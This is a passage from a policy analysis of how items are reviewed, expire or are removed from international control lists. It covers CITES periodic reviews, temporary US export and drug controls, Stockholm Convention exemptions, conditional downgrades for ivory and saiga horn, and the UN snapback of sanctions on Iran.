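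Estimating the second figure requires a large sample. Suppose the parties will accept removals only if fewer than 2% go wrong. Even with no failures, it would take about 150 independent removals to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%. Watters and Cassey's figure would allow that many, since 2% of 41,400 is more than 800 species. But species removed together as a group are not independent cases. The parties have also tended to remove the safest species first, so a good record would not prove that they could safely remove more.

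## Periodic review as a route to removal

A periodic review is a scheduled re-examination of listed items that does not wait for a party to propose a change. It could help with species that nobody will pay to remove because nobody trades them. But a review only produces a finding, and the listing stands unless the parties vote to change it. If the reviewers run out of money, or a recommendation to delete never reaches a vote, the item stays on the list, whereas under default expiry the same inaction would remove it.

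### How CITES reviews a species

CITES reviews its appendices under Resolution Conf. 14.8, which dates from 2007. The 2016 CITES document *Revision of Resolution Conf. 14.8 (Rev. CoP16) on Periodic Review of species* sets out the procedure, and later revisions have kept its main steps.

The Animals Committee and the Plants Committee, which give the conference scientific advice, run the reviews. After every second conference, they choose a "practical subset" of listed species to examine over the next two intervals between conferences, usually about six years in total. Before they choose, the Secretariat arranges a screening if it has the money. CITES's *Selection of Species for the Periodic Review* (2024) describes the latest screening, in which the UN Environment Programme's World Conservation Monitoring Centre looked for Appendix I species with commercial trade from the wild between 2013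 and 2022, and for species in either appendix with little or no recorded trade. The committees also receive each candidate's conservation status, range, listing date and, if known, the criteria used to list it.

The committees should not select a species that was the subject of a listing proposal at any of the last three conferences, whether or not the proposal passed. They also exclude the great whales, species under another CITES review, and species that have had a periodic review in the past ten years. The rule on recent proposals avoids duplicated work, but it also keeps the most disputed species out of the process. In 2024 it excluded the peregrine falcon, which Canada had tried to downgrade in 2016, and giraffes, which the parties had listed in 2019.

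The Secretariat then sends the list to all parties and gives the range states 60 days to comment and to volunteer as reviewers. If nobody volunteers to review a species within two intervals between conferences, the committee drops it from the review, and its listing continues.

A volunteer writes the review, ideally as a proposal to amend the appendices. The committee checks it against the ordinary listing criteria and recommends keeping the species where it is, moving it to another appendix or deleting it. A review can therefore lead to tighter controls, as in 2015, when the Plants Committee endorsed moving three cacti from Appendix II to Appendix I.

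If the committee recommends a change, the Secretariat invites the range states to propose it at the next conference. If they all decline, the committee may ask Switzerland, the treaty's depositary government, to submit the proposal. The parties then vote under the usual two-thirds rule.

### What the reviews have produced

CITES's *Overview of Species Under Review* (2024) describes seven reviews that the committees considered in 2021 and two more that Mexico submitted in 2024. Five of the nine led to weaker controls.

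| Species | Reviewer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican prairie dog | Mexico | Moved from Appendix I to II in 2022 |
| Aleutian cackling goose | United States | Moved from Appendix I to II in 2022 |
| Short-tailed albatross | United States | Moved from Appendix I to II in 2022 |
| Coahuila box turtle | Mexico | Kept in Appendix I |
| *Aphonopelma pallidum*, a tarantula | Mexico | Kept in Appendix II |
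| *Ariocarpus retusus*, a cactus | Mexico | Kept in Appendix I |
| *Ceratozamia hildae*, a cycad | Mexico | Kept in Appendix I |
| Guadalupe fur seal | Mexico | Moved from Appendix I to II in 2025 |
| Caribbean monk seal | Mexico | Deleted from Appendix I in 2025 |

All five proposals that followed from these reviews passed. This makes the process look more successful than it is, because it excludes recently disputed species and its screening favours those with little trade. Governments also choose which reviews to volunteer for, and may prefer the ones likely to end in a change they want. Still, at least two of the five relaxations at Samarkand began as periodic reviews, so the process accounts for a good part of CITES's few removals.

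According to CITES's *Periodic Review of the Appendices* (2016), the Plants Committee decided in 2015 to keep 39 kinds of plant from Madagascar, including 17 aloes and 10 euphorbias, in their current appendices. It had evidence that people were again collecting one of them, the succulent *Pachypodium brevicaule*, from the wild to sell to tourists. The only plant the committee recommended deleting was *Tillandsia mauryana*, a Mexican relative of the pineapple. Nobody was trading wild specimens of it internationally, most of the plants grew in a protected area, and the main threat was habitat loss, which trade permits do not prevent.

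The two batches are too small and too different to show how often listings are unnecessary in general. But they show that reviewers are willing to recommend removal when the evidence supports it, and that many old listings remain after review.

### Reviews that never happen

Many reviews stop before they reach a finding because there are too few reviewers. Mexico and the United States wrote all nine of the reviews in the table. In 2024 the Secretariat proposed dropping eight other entries from the review because nobody had volunteered to assess them. They included the ostrich, the Guatemalan fir and the Atitlán grebe, which is extinct and should have been easier to review than most. In 2012 the Animals Committee dropped a whole group of small wild cats from the review after parties failed to answer a request for reviewers.

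CITES records that one form of the channel-billed toucan entered Appendix II "accidentally", when the parties adopted an updated reference work on bird names. The parties never judged that this toucan needed control. The Animals Committee put it forward for review, and the United States offered technical help, but by the time of the 2024 overview no range state had confirmed that it would carry out the review. The toucan's listing persists by default, just as any other listing does.

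Even a simple case can take years. The committee selected the Caribbean monk seal for review in 2011, then put off a decision until the parties had agreed on how to treat extinct species, which they did in 2016. Mexico submitted a review in 2024, and the deletion followed in 2025. Under the same rules, however, the committee's working group favoured keeping the Guam flying fox, an extinct bat that Appendix II covers as part of a group, because traders could otherwise use its name to ship similar bats without permits.

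Money is the other constraint. The committees should have chosen a new set of species in June 2023, but the Secretariat could not afford the screening. The United States later paid for it, and the committees took up the selection in July 2024, with reviews to run until the 2028 conference. In 2016 the Secretariat estimated that consultants and a database of reviews might cost $50,000 to $75,000 over three years. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 November* (2025) gives the annual budgets that the parties approved for 2026 to 2028, which total about $21.2 million. Even the higher estimate is less than 0.4% of that total. The estimate excludes the reviews themselves, which volunteers pay for, and the resolution suggests enlisting graduate students.

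### The committees' complaints and two amendments

In 2014 the two committees met jointly and shared their "frustrations" with the process. They set up a working group, whose proposals appear in CITES's *Revision of Resolution Conf. 14.8 (Rev. CoP16) on Periodic Review of Species* (2016). The most important one made a finding less certain to lead to a vote. Under the old rules, if a committee agreed that a species was in the wrong appendix, a proposal had to go to the conference, and the depositary government had to submit it if no range state would. The 2016 revision made that last step optional.

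The committees reasoned that their job was to advise, and that a review could help range states manage a species even if its listing did not change. They also defined success to include reviews that find a species correctly listed. That is sensible, since judging the process only by removals would push reviewers towards removing species. But the change also means that a committee can find a listing wrong without anyone having to ask the parties to correct it. This does not seem to have mattered for the nine recent reviews, because the governments that wrote them were willing to make the proposals themselves, but it would matter for a species whose range states were indifferent.

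The Secretariat doubted that the revision would simplify or speed up the process. It pointed out that volunteers typically come forward in the first interval between conferences. With new selections only after every second conference, the committees could have little to do for another three years if a list attracted few volunteers.

The parties amended the resolution again at Samarkand in November 2025, deleting "criterion D", under which the committees were not to review species whose status, range and trade had clearly not changed and whose listing could not need amending. Nobody had worked out how to measure "no change", so the 2024 screening had ignored the criterion. The Secretariat had suggested studying it further, but the committees preferred to delete it. The United States agreed that the criterion was poorly defined and had not been useful (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, *Tentative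 U.S. Negotiating Positions*, 2025). China objected that the amendment might burden periodic review.

China's concern about the burden was valid in principle, because removing an exclusion enlarges the pool of candidates. In practice the burden should hardly change, since the latest screening had not applied the exclusion and the committees choose how many species to review. A better reason for deleting criterion D is that excluding species whose circumstances have not changed since 1975 makes sense only if the original listings were right, and some may have been mistakes, made before the parties had any formal criteria.

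### Lists that governments review every year or two

The participating states of the Wassenaar Arrangement review its export control lists every year. Government experts work on proposals, and a plenary meeting then adopts changes by consensus. The same round can add an item, raise a threshold or delete an entry. Fixed performance limits soon go out of date, and exporters complain to their own governments. The criteria for selecting items include whether they are available from countries outside the arrangement. A government that wants to relax a control therefore has a regular occasion to propose it and an industry willing to prepare the case, though any other participant can block the change.

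The Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinates export controls on materials and equipment useful for chemical and biological weapons, also works by consensus and revises its lists regularly. In 2022 it deleted cholera toxin but kept the bacterium that produces it on the list. The likely argument for deletion is that the toxin is a poor weapon, because it acts mainly in the gut, and that laboratories routinely use it in research. But the group's discussions are confidential. Because outsiders cannot readily tell which argument persuaded its members or whether anyone disagreed, the deletion is a weak precedent for other toxins.

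The domestic US list of "select agents" comes closer to having a legally binding review. Laboratories must register and pass security checks before they can hold these dangerous microbes and toxins. A 2002 law requires the health and agriculture departments to review their parts of the list at least every two years. To change the list, they normally have to publish a proposal, take public comments and explain their final decision.

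In January 2025 the departments removed African horse sickness virus and three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and can spread to people. Researchers had complained for years that the security rules for *Brucella* hindered work on vaccines for cattle and wildlife. Although the law requires a review every two years, the change came almost five years after the departments began asking for comments on possible removals in 2020. Because a single government can act without the agreement of other states, the example is better evidence that requiring a decision is useful than that a treaty body could easily reach one.

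### Review on request under the drug conventions

The drug conventions set no timetable for reviewing the substances in their schedules. A review starts when a government asks for one or WHO decides to carry one out. More than thirty years passed between WHO's 1992 advice on coca leaf and the 2025 review, and more than fifty passed before cannabis had its first formal review.

The later stages of review are stronger under the drug conventions than under CITES. WHO's experts do the assessment, whereas a CITES review depends on a government volunteering and may never happen. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs then has to decide on any change that WHO recommends, as it eventually did with cannabis. Unlike CITES, however, the drug conventions have no timetable for selecting what to review.

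### What turns a review into a removal

A fixed calendar helps because supporters of removal do not have to get an item onto the agenda themselves. It probably matters most for old listings that few people care about, since nobody is likely to request a review of them. But scheduled reviews achieve little without funding, as CITES found in 2023. A review needs its own budget for both screening and assessments. Otherwise the species reviewed will be those that occur in the few countries whose governments are willing to assess them.

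Someone should also have a duty to put the result before the parties. CITES dropped this duty in 2016, but restoring it would probably help less than requiring that the reviews be done. The committees' recent recommendations for change all reached the conference, while at least eight other entries never received a finding. If no range state volunteers, the Secretariat could be required to commission the review from an outside expert. That would have dealt with the grebe and the toucan at little cost, though a species with poor population data would still need fieldwork that only its range states can readily arrange.

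The last requirement is that the parties respond publicly to each review finding. CITES committees report their conclusions to the conference, but the parties do not have to respond to a finding that nobody turns into a proposal. Under the drug conventions, WHO's advice to keep coca leaf in Schedule I led to no vote. A rule could require the parties to accept or reject every finding by a set date, including a finding to keep the item, and to publish their reasons. An unsuccessful applicant would then know what evidence was missing, and the next reviewers could check whether the reasons still held. The rule would not force a reluctant majority to vote for removal, and where decisions require consensus, one state could still refuse, but that state would have to explain why.

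## Listings that expire by default and listings that persist

Where decisions need consensus and listings persist by default, one state can keep an item listed for as long as it likes by opposing its removal. If listings expire by default, the same disagreement would end the control once its term ran out. Default persistence and default expiry describe individual listings, not the treaty as a whole. A treaty can run indefinitely while its listings expire one by one, or it can end on a fixed date, as under some proposals for AI agreements, without setting any date for the items on its list.

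### What the default decides

Let *s* be the share of voting parties that want to keep a control, and *m* the majority that the treaty requires. Under persistence, the parties can remove the item only if a share of at least *m* votes against the control, so the control survives if *s* is greater than 1 − *m*. Under expiry, it survives only if *s* is at least *m*. The default therefore settles the outcome whenever

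1 − *m* < *s* < *m*

Under a two-thirds rule, the default determines the outcome when between one-third and two-thirds of the parties support a control. If 120 parties vote and 41 to 79 of them support the control, it stays on the list if listings persist by default and lapses if they expire by default. Under a simple majority, the default matters only if the vote is tied or never takes place. Under consensus, the default determines the outcome whenever the parties are not unanimous, so a single party can preserve a listing that persists by default or end one that expires by default.

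The CITES conference in Samarkand shows how often real votes fall in this range. The table shows the first recorded votes on loosening a control, all of which failed, as if they had been votes on renewing the control.

| Control | Votes for keeping it | If renewal needs two-thirds | If renewal needs a simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parlatore's podocarp in Appendix I | 38 of 107 (36%) | Lapses | Lapses |
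| Southern African giraffes in Appendix II | 48 of 97 (49%) | Lapses | Lapses |
| African padauk in Appendix II | 57 of 108 (53%) | Lapses | Continues |
| Red doussié in Appendix II | 56 of 105 (53%) | Lapses | Continues |
| Peregrine falcon in Appendix I | 74 of 135 (55%) | Lapses | Continues |
| Ban on white rhino horn sales | 70 of 101 (69%) | Continues | Continues |
| Black rhino in Appendix I | 80 of 108 (74%) | Continues | Continues |
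| Ban on ivory sales | 81 of 103 (79%) | Continues | Continues |

With default expiry and a two-thirds rule, five of the eight controls would have ended. Some delegates would probably have voted differently if a control had been about to lapse, so the table illustrates the arithmetic and does not predict their votes.

The default also determines which state's threshold decides when a control ends. The three states in the earlier example would lift a control once the chance that the hazard remains falls below 10%, 4% and 2% respectively. Under consensus, a listing that persists by default stays in force until the chance is below 2%, but one that expires by default ends as soon as the chance is below 10%, because the least cautious state then refuses to renew it. At 8%, the other two states would still think lifting the control was a mistake, but they could not prevent it.

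### A temporary class of US export controls

*Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2012), issued by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, created the 0Y521 series, a small control list whose entries expire by default. The series is for items, typically emerging technologies, that no existing entry on the US control list covers. The Commerce Department can add an item, with the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, if the item offers at least a significant military or intelligence advantage or if foreign policy reasons justify control. Exporters then need a licence for almost every destination.

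Under the legal text in eCFR's *Regional stability*, the temporary control on an item ends after one year unless the agency has moved the item to an ordinary entry. The agency can extend the control twice, by a year each time, but only if the US government has proposed a multilateral control to a body such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. An extension beyond three years requires the Under Secretary for Industry and Security to determine that it is in the country's national security or foreign policy interests, and the agency must publish that determination.

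| Item | Temporary listing | Decision by other governments | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosensor systems | 28 March 2013 | Australia Group declined to control them | Lapsed 28 March 2014 |
| Software and technology for folding aircraft wings | 1 July 2014 | Wassenaar agreed to a control in 2014 | Lasting control from 21 May 2015 |
| Epoxy that hides components from X-ray imaging | 16 November 2015 | Not stated | End date of 16 November 2016, no extension shown |
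| Lithium targets for producing tritium | 8 August 2016 | Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed in June 2017 | Lasting control from 5 April 2018 |
| AI software for analysing geospatial imagery | 6 January 2020 | No consensus at Wassenaar | Lapsed in January 2023 after two extensions |

Three of these five controls ended, a higher rate than on any of the treaty lists. But where the agency explained the outcome, it depended on whether other governments would join the control, not on a reassessment of the hazard. After the Australia Group declined to control biosensors, the United States let its own control lapse. One commenter had warned of "chilling effects toward academic research", but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2014) dismissed the comment as moot because the control had ended, and did not address the argument.

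The geospatial control came closest to a control on an AI capability. The Bureau of Industry and Security added it directly to the temporary series in *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020). The entry covered software for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of image-recognition system, to find objects such as vehicles or houses in images taken from above. It was narrow because the software had to have four listed features, including a graphical interface and a particular way of matching objects that appear at different angles.

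The agency extended the control in January 2021 because Wassenaar had not formally met during the pandemic, and again in January 2022 because Wassenaar's talks in 2021 had been too limited. The second notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), called the extension "merely technical" and offered no new evidence about the software. According to the bureau's *Emerging Technology Division* page, the United States never obtained consensus and the control expired in January 2023. The same page lists 46 other controls on emerging technologies, all agreed at Wassenaar or in the Australia Group.

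The tritium targets show that a control can lapse by accident. Their one-year listing expired on 8 August 2017, but the lasting control did not take effect until April 2018. The amendment history in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the official table of temporary listings, shows no extension in between. Under the rule as written, the licence requirement therefore seems to have lapsed for almost eight months, even though the Nuclear Suppliers Group had already agreed that the targets needed control. The Bureau's *Reclassification of Targets for the Production of Tritium* (2018) argued that even a 30-day delay could let exporters ship the targets to dangerous users.

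Expiry can also make it hard to tell which listings are still in force. In June 2026, the table in CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still included the epoxy and the geospatial software, years after their end dates.

### Temporary listings of new drugs

US drug law uses both defaults. An ordinary listing persists because, under the statute as published by GovInfo, the Attorney General can remove a drug from the schedules only after finding that it does not meet the requirements for any of them. In an emergency, the Attorney General can place a new substance in Schedule I after 30 days' notice. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 21, §811*, this listing ends after two years but can be extended by one year while proceedings for a permanent listing are under way.

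These time limits have tended to grow. In 2012 the U.S. Congress doubled both, from one year to two years and from six months to one year, according to the amendment notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. A later bill would have created a new schedule with temporary listings of up to five years.

Fentanyl-related substances, a class of chemical relatives of the opioid fentanyl, stayed under temporary control for more than seven years. The government listed them as an emergency measure in February 2018, so the usual three-year maximum would have ended in February 2021. Congress instead extended the order repeatedly, according to Senator Cornyn. The U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) then made the control permanent, as the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) explains. Legislators may have had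 good reasons each time, since overdoses were killing very large numbers of people.

### Exemptions that expire under the Stockholm Convention

Controls become stricter when an exemption expires. When the Stockholm Convention lists a chemical, a party can register for a specific exemption to continue a particular use. Under Article 4, quoted in the Stockholm Convention's *Revised review process for entries in the Register of Specific Exemptions*, each registration expires five years after the Convention takes effect for that chemical, unless the party chose an earlier date or the conference grants an extension. The listing persists, so the full controls then apply to that use as well. The burden of seeking an extension therefore falls on governments whose industries still want the chemical.

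Governments have rarely asked to extend an exemption. The Stockholm Convention's *Requests for extension of an exemption in the Register* records only one use of the extension process, by the Republic of Korea for PFOA and PFOS, two groups of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals. Requests may be rare because the deadline pushed users to find substitutes, because few industries needed the exemptions in the first place, or because negotiators chose generous terms when they listed the chemical. The parties can agree on expiry dates for particular exemptions, as South Africa's Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment notes.

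The Stockholm Convention's *Expiration and Withdrawal* states that once no party holds a given type of exemption, no party can register for it again. The parties have closed some exemptions for PFOS this way, according to the UK government's *Amendments Annexes Stockholm Convention Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2024). The conference can still create a new exemption, but only by amending the listing, as it did for the use of UV-328 in aircraft.

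### What expiry has in its favour

Evidence about some items goes out of date quickly. A judgement made in 2020 about which software gives a military advantage could easily be wrong by 2023, and if listings persist by default, the software would stay listed until someone made a case against it. Expiry forces a decision by a known date, but the geospatial extensions show that this decision can be made without anyone looking at the evidence.

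US export controls are a longer example of routine renewal. The Export Administration Act, the law behind them, expired in August 2001, but the President used emergency powers to keep its regulations in force, renewing them by successive notices for almost 17 years until Congress passed a replacement in August 2018. A single expiry date for a whole statute, or for a treaty's entire control list, would be harder to enforce than one for a single item, because letting every control lapse at once would be reckless.

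Expiry also shifts the work to those who want to keep the control. This would help clear items that stay listed because nobody has enough reason to pay for a removal proposal. The toucan that entered CITES by accident, for example, would have left Appendix II without a reviewer, a proposal or a vote. But the governments with the best reason to keep a control are sometimes too poor to defend it. If a species' range states could not afford a new survey every few years, its protection might lapse. An expiry rule is safer for technologies that wealthy governments monitor closely than for plants in countries with few botanists.

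A time limit may make governments more willing to list an item. A state that doubts the evidence risks less by agreeing to a three-year control than to one that others could keep in place against its wishes. None of these cases tests this claim among treaty parties, but they show that governments allow themselves faster procedures for temporary controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations to Add XBS Epoxy System* (2015) listed the epoxy without advance notice, partly because exporters might otherwise have rushed to ship it. The fentanyl case gives doubters reason to be wary of agreeing to a temporary control, since the people who decide on renewal may be under much more pressure to keep it than to end it.

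### What can go wrong at the deadline

If listings expire by default and renewing them requires consensus, each party can veto a control every time it comes up for renewal. Even a party that did not think the item harmless could threaten to let the listing lapse in order to win an unrelated concession, and it could ask for more if the others valued the control highly. Wassenaar's failure to agree on the geospatial software shows how easily consensus can fail.

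Opponents of a listing could also let it expire, without having to win an argument, by delaying a report or filling the meeting with procedural disputes. The pandemic caused a similar delay when it stopped Wassenaar from meeting in 2020. The geospatial control survived only because a single government could extend it alone, and a treaty conference that could not meet would not have that option. US drug law offers a partial remedy by allowing an extra year while proceedings are under way. A treaty could likewise extend a listing once, for a fixed period, if the conference failed to meet or had not finished its review.

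A known lapse date also gives companies time to build up stock and sign contracts for delivery on the first day without control. This matters more when the parties could not undo the damage. If they relisted a timber species six months after it lapsed, most of the trees would probably still be standing, but nobody can recall software once buyers have copied it. An accidental gap like the one for the tritium targets would therefore be far more serious for an item that people can copy.

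Even a small risk of accidental lapse adds up. Suppose the parties fail to renew a needed control 5% of the time, because of a missed deadline, a hold-out or a cancelled meeting. A control that has to last 30 years would need nine renewals under three-year terms, and the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. Ten-year terms would need only two renewals, and the chance would fall to about 10%. The 5% is invented, but the calculation shows why short terms suit hazards that are likely to pass soon.

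Finally, renewals could overload the agenda. About 390 species have individual listings in CITES Appendix II. If each listing lasted ten years and the parties met every three, each conference would have about 117 renewals for these species alone, more than twice the 51 proposals of all kinds at the Samarkand conference. The parties would almost certainly renew most of them in a single block, so they would have the drawbacks of expiry without the reconsideration that was supposed to justify it.

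### Designs between the two defaults

A treaty can list each new item for a short first term and keep it listed after that only if the parties confirm it. The 0Y521 series and the US rules on emergency drug listings both follow this pattern. The parties have to decide again when they know more about the item, but they do not have to keep renewing the listing after that. This design would work better against hasty listings than outdated ones, because a confirmed item would stay listed by default and could be removed only through the ordinary procedure, so the treaty would still need periodic review.

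Another option is to require a smaller majority for renewal than for listing. If a treaty required two-thirds to list an item and half to renew it, a majority of voting parties would decide whether the control continued. Under this rule, the controls on padauk, red doussié and the peregrine in the table of Samarkand votes would have continued, while the giraffe listing would have lapsed by a single vote. If renewal required only one-third, the result would be almost the same as if listings persisted until two-thirds voted to remove them, except that someone would have to call the renewal vote.

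None of the systems described above requires a smaller majority to renew a listing than to adopt one. Under such a rule, states numerous enough to block a new listing might be too few to block its renewal, so expiry would reassure them less. Where decisions require consensus, a similar compromise would be to renew a listing unless several parties objected, so that a single objector could not end it.

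A treaty can also attach conditions to renewal. The 0Y521 rules require the United States to have sought a multilateral control before it extends its own, so the agency cannot extend a temporary listing without trying to settle its future. The condition would be more useful if it also covered the hazard. For example, the parties could require an updated hazard assessment before any renewal and publish it with the decision. Even a block renewal would then require someone to examine each item.

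Some Stockholm exemptions combine regular review with a final date. The text published in the Dutch government's official gazette, Officiële Bekendmakingen, includes an exemption for articles containing two flame retardants. The conference reviews whether the exemption is still needed at every second ordinary meeting, but it must end by 2030. This works well for an exemption because its users know how long they have to find a substitute. A fixed final date makes much less sense for a control on a hazard, since nobody can know when the hazard will have passed.

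## Downgrades that reverse if their conditions fail

When parties are unsure whether a hazard has passed, they can relax a control provisionally and arrange in advance for it to return. A conditional downgrade has four parts: the control being relaxed, the condition for keeping it relaxed, someone to judge whether that condition still holds, and the stricter control that returns if it does not. This return, called reversion or snapback, needs no new vote to list the item. Without it, supporters of the control would have to win such a vote while the trade continued. Parties can attach the same terms to a quota or exemption that leaves an item in its tier.

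### CITES quotas and the route back to Appendix I

Under Annex 4 of the CITES listing criteria, if a species moves from Appendix I to Appendix II with an export quota for a limited period, the quota falls to zero when that period ends. It stays at zero until two-thirds of the parties vote for a new one. This is the most dependable form of reversion in CITES because it doesn't require anyone to prove harm or accuse a government of wrongdoing.

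The species stays in Appendix II, however, and returning it to Appendix I takes much longer. A party or a scientific committee informs the Secretariat if it learns that a country is breaking its quota or neglecting the promised management. If the Secretariat cannot resolve the problem, it tells the Standing Committee, which oversees the treaty between conferences. The Standing Committee may then recommend that all parties suspend trade in CITES-listed species with that country, and it may ask the depositary government to propose returning the species to Appendix I.

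The conference would still have to adopt that proposal by a two-thirds majority, so the return to Appendix I is not automatic. A suspension can come sooner, but it can cover all the country's trade in listed species, which is a severe response to one broken quota.

### Elephants and the ivory sales

The parties moved the African elephant to Appendix I at their 1989 conference. CITES's *Consideration of proposals for the transfer of African elephant populations* acknowledges that some populations may not have met the criteria. The conference also created a special procedure for returning such populations to Appendix II. A panel of up to six experts reviews each proposal. It considers the number of elephants, anti-poaching work, whether the country can keep legal and illegal ivory apart, and whether significant amounts of ivory poached elsewhere pass through the country. The parties must take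 the panel's report into account but need not follow it.

CITES's *Resolution Conf. 10.10 (Rev. CoP16)* records that some elephant populations returned to Appendix II in 1997 and 2000. The first ivory sales covered up to 59.1 tons from three countries. According to IWMC, those countries first had to correct the enforcement weaknesses the panel had found, withdraw their reservations on the 1989 listing, and commit to international cooperation on enforcement. They also needed a way to reinvest the revenue in elephant conservation. The Standing Committee had to agree on a mechanism for halting the trade and returning the populations to Appendix I if the countries broke the conditions or illegal hunting escalated.

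*CITES CoP20 Amendments to Appendices I and II* (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 2026) lists the current terms for elephants in Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe. The four countries may export hunting trophies, live animals, hides, hair and leather goods, and Namibia and Zimbabwe may also export certain ivory jewellery or carvings for non-commercial purposes. All other elephant products, including raw ivory, count as Appendix I specimens. The Standing Committee can stop some or all of the permitted trade if exporting or importing countries break the rules, or if the trade has "proven detrimental impacts" on other elephant populations.

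The dispute over the 2008 ivory sale suggests that such harm would be very hard to prove. Humane World for Animals says that the sale caused a massive spike in poaching. IWMC's *CITES CoP18* (2021) instead blames the nine-year moratorium on further sales. Both organisations are campaign groups with a position to defend. The moratorium began when the sale was completed on 6 November 2008, so any later rise in poaching is consistent with either explanation. To test which is right, researchers would have to estimate how many elephants poachers would have killed without the sale, or with further sales, and account for changes in demand for ivory and the quality of policing.

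If the Standing Committee had needed proof of harm before it could halt ivory sales, it would probably never have acted. A measurable condition would be easier to apply. CITES already monitors the proportion of illegally killed elephants, so the parties could agree that trade stops if that proportion rises by a stated amount, whatever the cause. This rule would sometimes stop a harmless trade, but the committee would not have to settle whether ivory sales increase poaching, which has divided the parties since 2008.

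Tanzania disputed the scope of the moratorium in 2010, when it proposed moving its elephants to Appendix II. According to CITES minutes, it argued that the moratorium applied only to countries whose elephants were already in Appendix II when the parties agreed to it.

### Saiga horn and a conifer

According to CITES's *Saiga antelopes (Saiga spp.)* (2025), the parties set a zero quota on commercial exports of wild saiga in 2019 and made an exception for Kazakhstan in 2025. The Times of Central Asia reports that a committee approved the exception by 111 votes to 7, but the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's final summary omits this vote. Of the recorded votes at Samarkand on loosening a control, it was the only one to reach two-thirds at the first attempt.

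The exception covers only whole horns that the Kazakh government owns and has marked and stockpiled. Before trade begins, the Secretariat and Kazakhstan must verify, in consultation with the Standing Committee's chair, that controls and tracing systems are in place in Kazakhstan and its trading partners. Kazakhstan must supervise the first shipment to each new partner. Exports may total no more than 30 tons before the 2028 conference. The Standing Committee can stop the trade if a country breaks the rules or the trade proves harmful to "the saiga population", but only if the Secretariat proposes it.

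WCS's *CITES CoP20 Decision Allows International Trade in Saiga Horn* (2025), a statement by a conservation group that opposed the change, describes the limit as 10 tonnes a year for three years, after which the quota returns to zero. The published annotation gives only the 30-ton total and makes further trade depend on a revised proposal. Readers can reasonably take this to mean that exports end automatically, but the parties should have said so explicitly. The Annex 4 rule on expired quotas applies to species that moved down from Appendix I under a quota, but this decision changed the terms for a species already in Appendix II.

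WCS calculates that 10 tonnes of horn represents at least 25,000 males. That is less than 1% of Kazakhstan's nearly 4 million saiga, but about equal to Mongolia's entire population. The danger is therefore mainly to Mongolia's saiga, if smugglers pass off horn poached there as Kazakh. WCS says that enforcement officers struggle to tell legal horn from illegal. Robin des Bois reports that Kazakhstan's existing stock is about 12 tonnes, so the 30-ton cap leaves room for horn not yet collected.

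The saiga wording does not explicitly cover harm to other populations, as the elephant annotation does, and Mongolia's saiga belong to a separate species. The committee could still read "the saiga population" to include them, though Kazakhstan might object. The check before trade begins is more useful because it can prevent harm without anyone having to reverse a decision. If WCS is right that adequate tracing systems do not yet exist, exports should not start. But Kazakhstan is one of the two parties that must verify its own controls.

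For Parlatore's podocarp, a conifer moved to Appendix II at the same conference, the parties kept most of the control from the start. The zero quota on commercial exports of wild specimens has no end date, and Argentina or any other party that wants to raise it must win a vote at a later conference. If studies in Bolivia find fewer trees than expected, there will be no commercial trade in wild specimens to stop. The quota alone did not win over the opponents, since the proposal that the committee rejected already included it. This approach suits an item that too little is known about, but people who want to sell wild specimens gain nothing until the parties vote again.

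### The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran

The best-known reversion clause concerns sanctions rather than a control schedule. Under a 2015 agreement with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and Germany, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. In return, Security Council Resolution 2231 ended the UN sanctions imposed by six earlier resolutions. The United States and its allies wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the agreement, but any permanent member, including Russia and China, could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to do so.

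The drafters solved this by reversing the question put to the vote. Sievers and Daws (2021), in *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, set out the procedure:

1. A state that participates in the agreement notifies the Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance".
2. The Council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member submits one within ten days, the Council's president must.
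3. If the Council does not adopt the resolution, the old sanctions return at the end of the 30 days.

A veto of this resolution restores the sanctions instead of blocking them. The sanctions also return if the resolution simply gets too few votes.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025) reports that a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the agreement by six months failed by the same margin a week later. Nine votes would have been just enough to pass an ordinary resolution restoring the sanctions, but Russia and China could have vetoed it. The outcome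 therefore depended on the Council voting on whether to keep the sanctions lifted instead of whether to restore them.

Iran, Russia and China deny that the sanctions returned. *UN Sanctions on Iran* (Sedehi, 2026) examines their three main arguments. One is that the Europeans acted in bad faith, because Iran had signed a new cooperation agreement with UN nuclear inspectors on 9 September. Another, which Security Council Report (2025) also records from the debates, is that the Europeans lost the right to use the procedure by breaking their own commitments. Sedehi notes that the International Court of Justice has generally been reluctant to accept this second kind of argument.

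Their third and most substantial argument is procedural. The 2015 agreement sets out several stages, together lasting up to 50 days, for settling a dispute before anyone notifies the Council. The Europeans began this process in January 2020, but the later stages never took place. Sedehi points out that the Europeans had criticised Iran for reducing its commitments without completing the same process.

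The United Kingdom replied that the resolution requires only a notification by a participant that believes there has been significant non-performance. This reading better fits the resolution's wording and the purpose of the procedure, which opponents were not supposed to be able to block. A process begun in late August 2025, with 50 days of dispute settlement followed by 30 days in the Council, would have run past 18 October, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire. But the Europeans were partly responsible for the lack of time because they had left the dispute open for more than five years.

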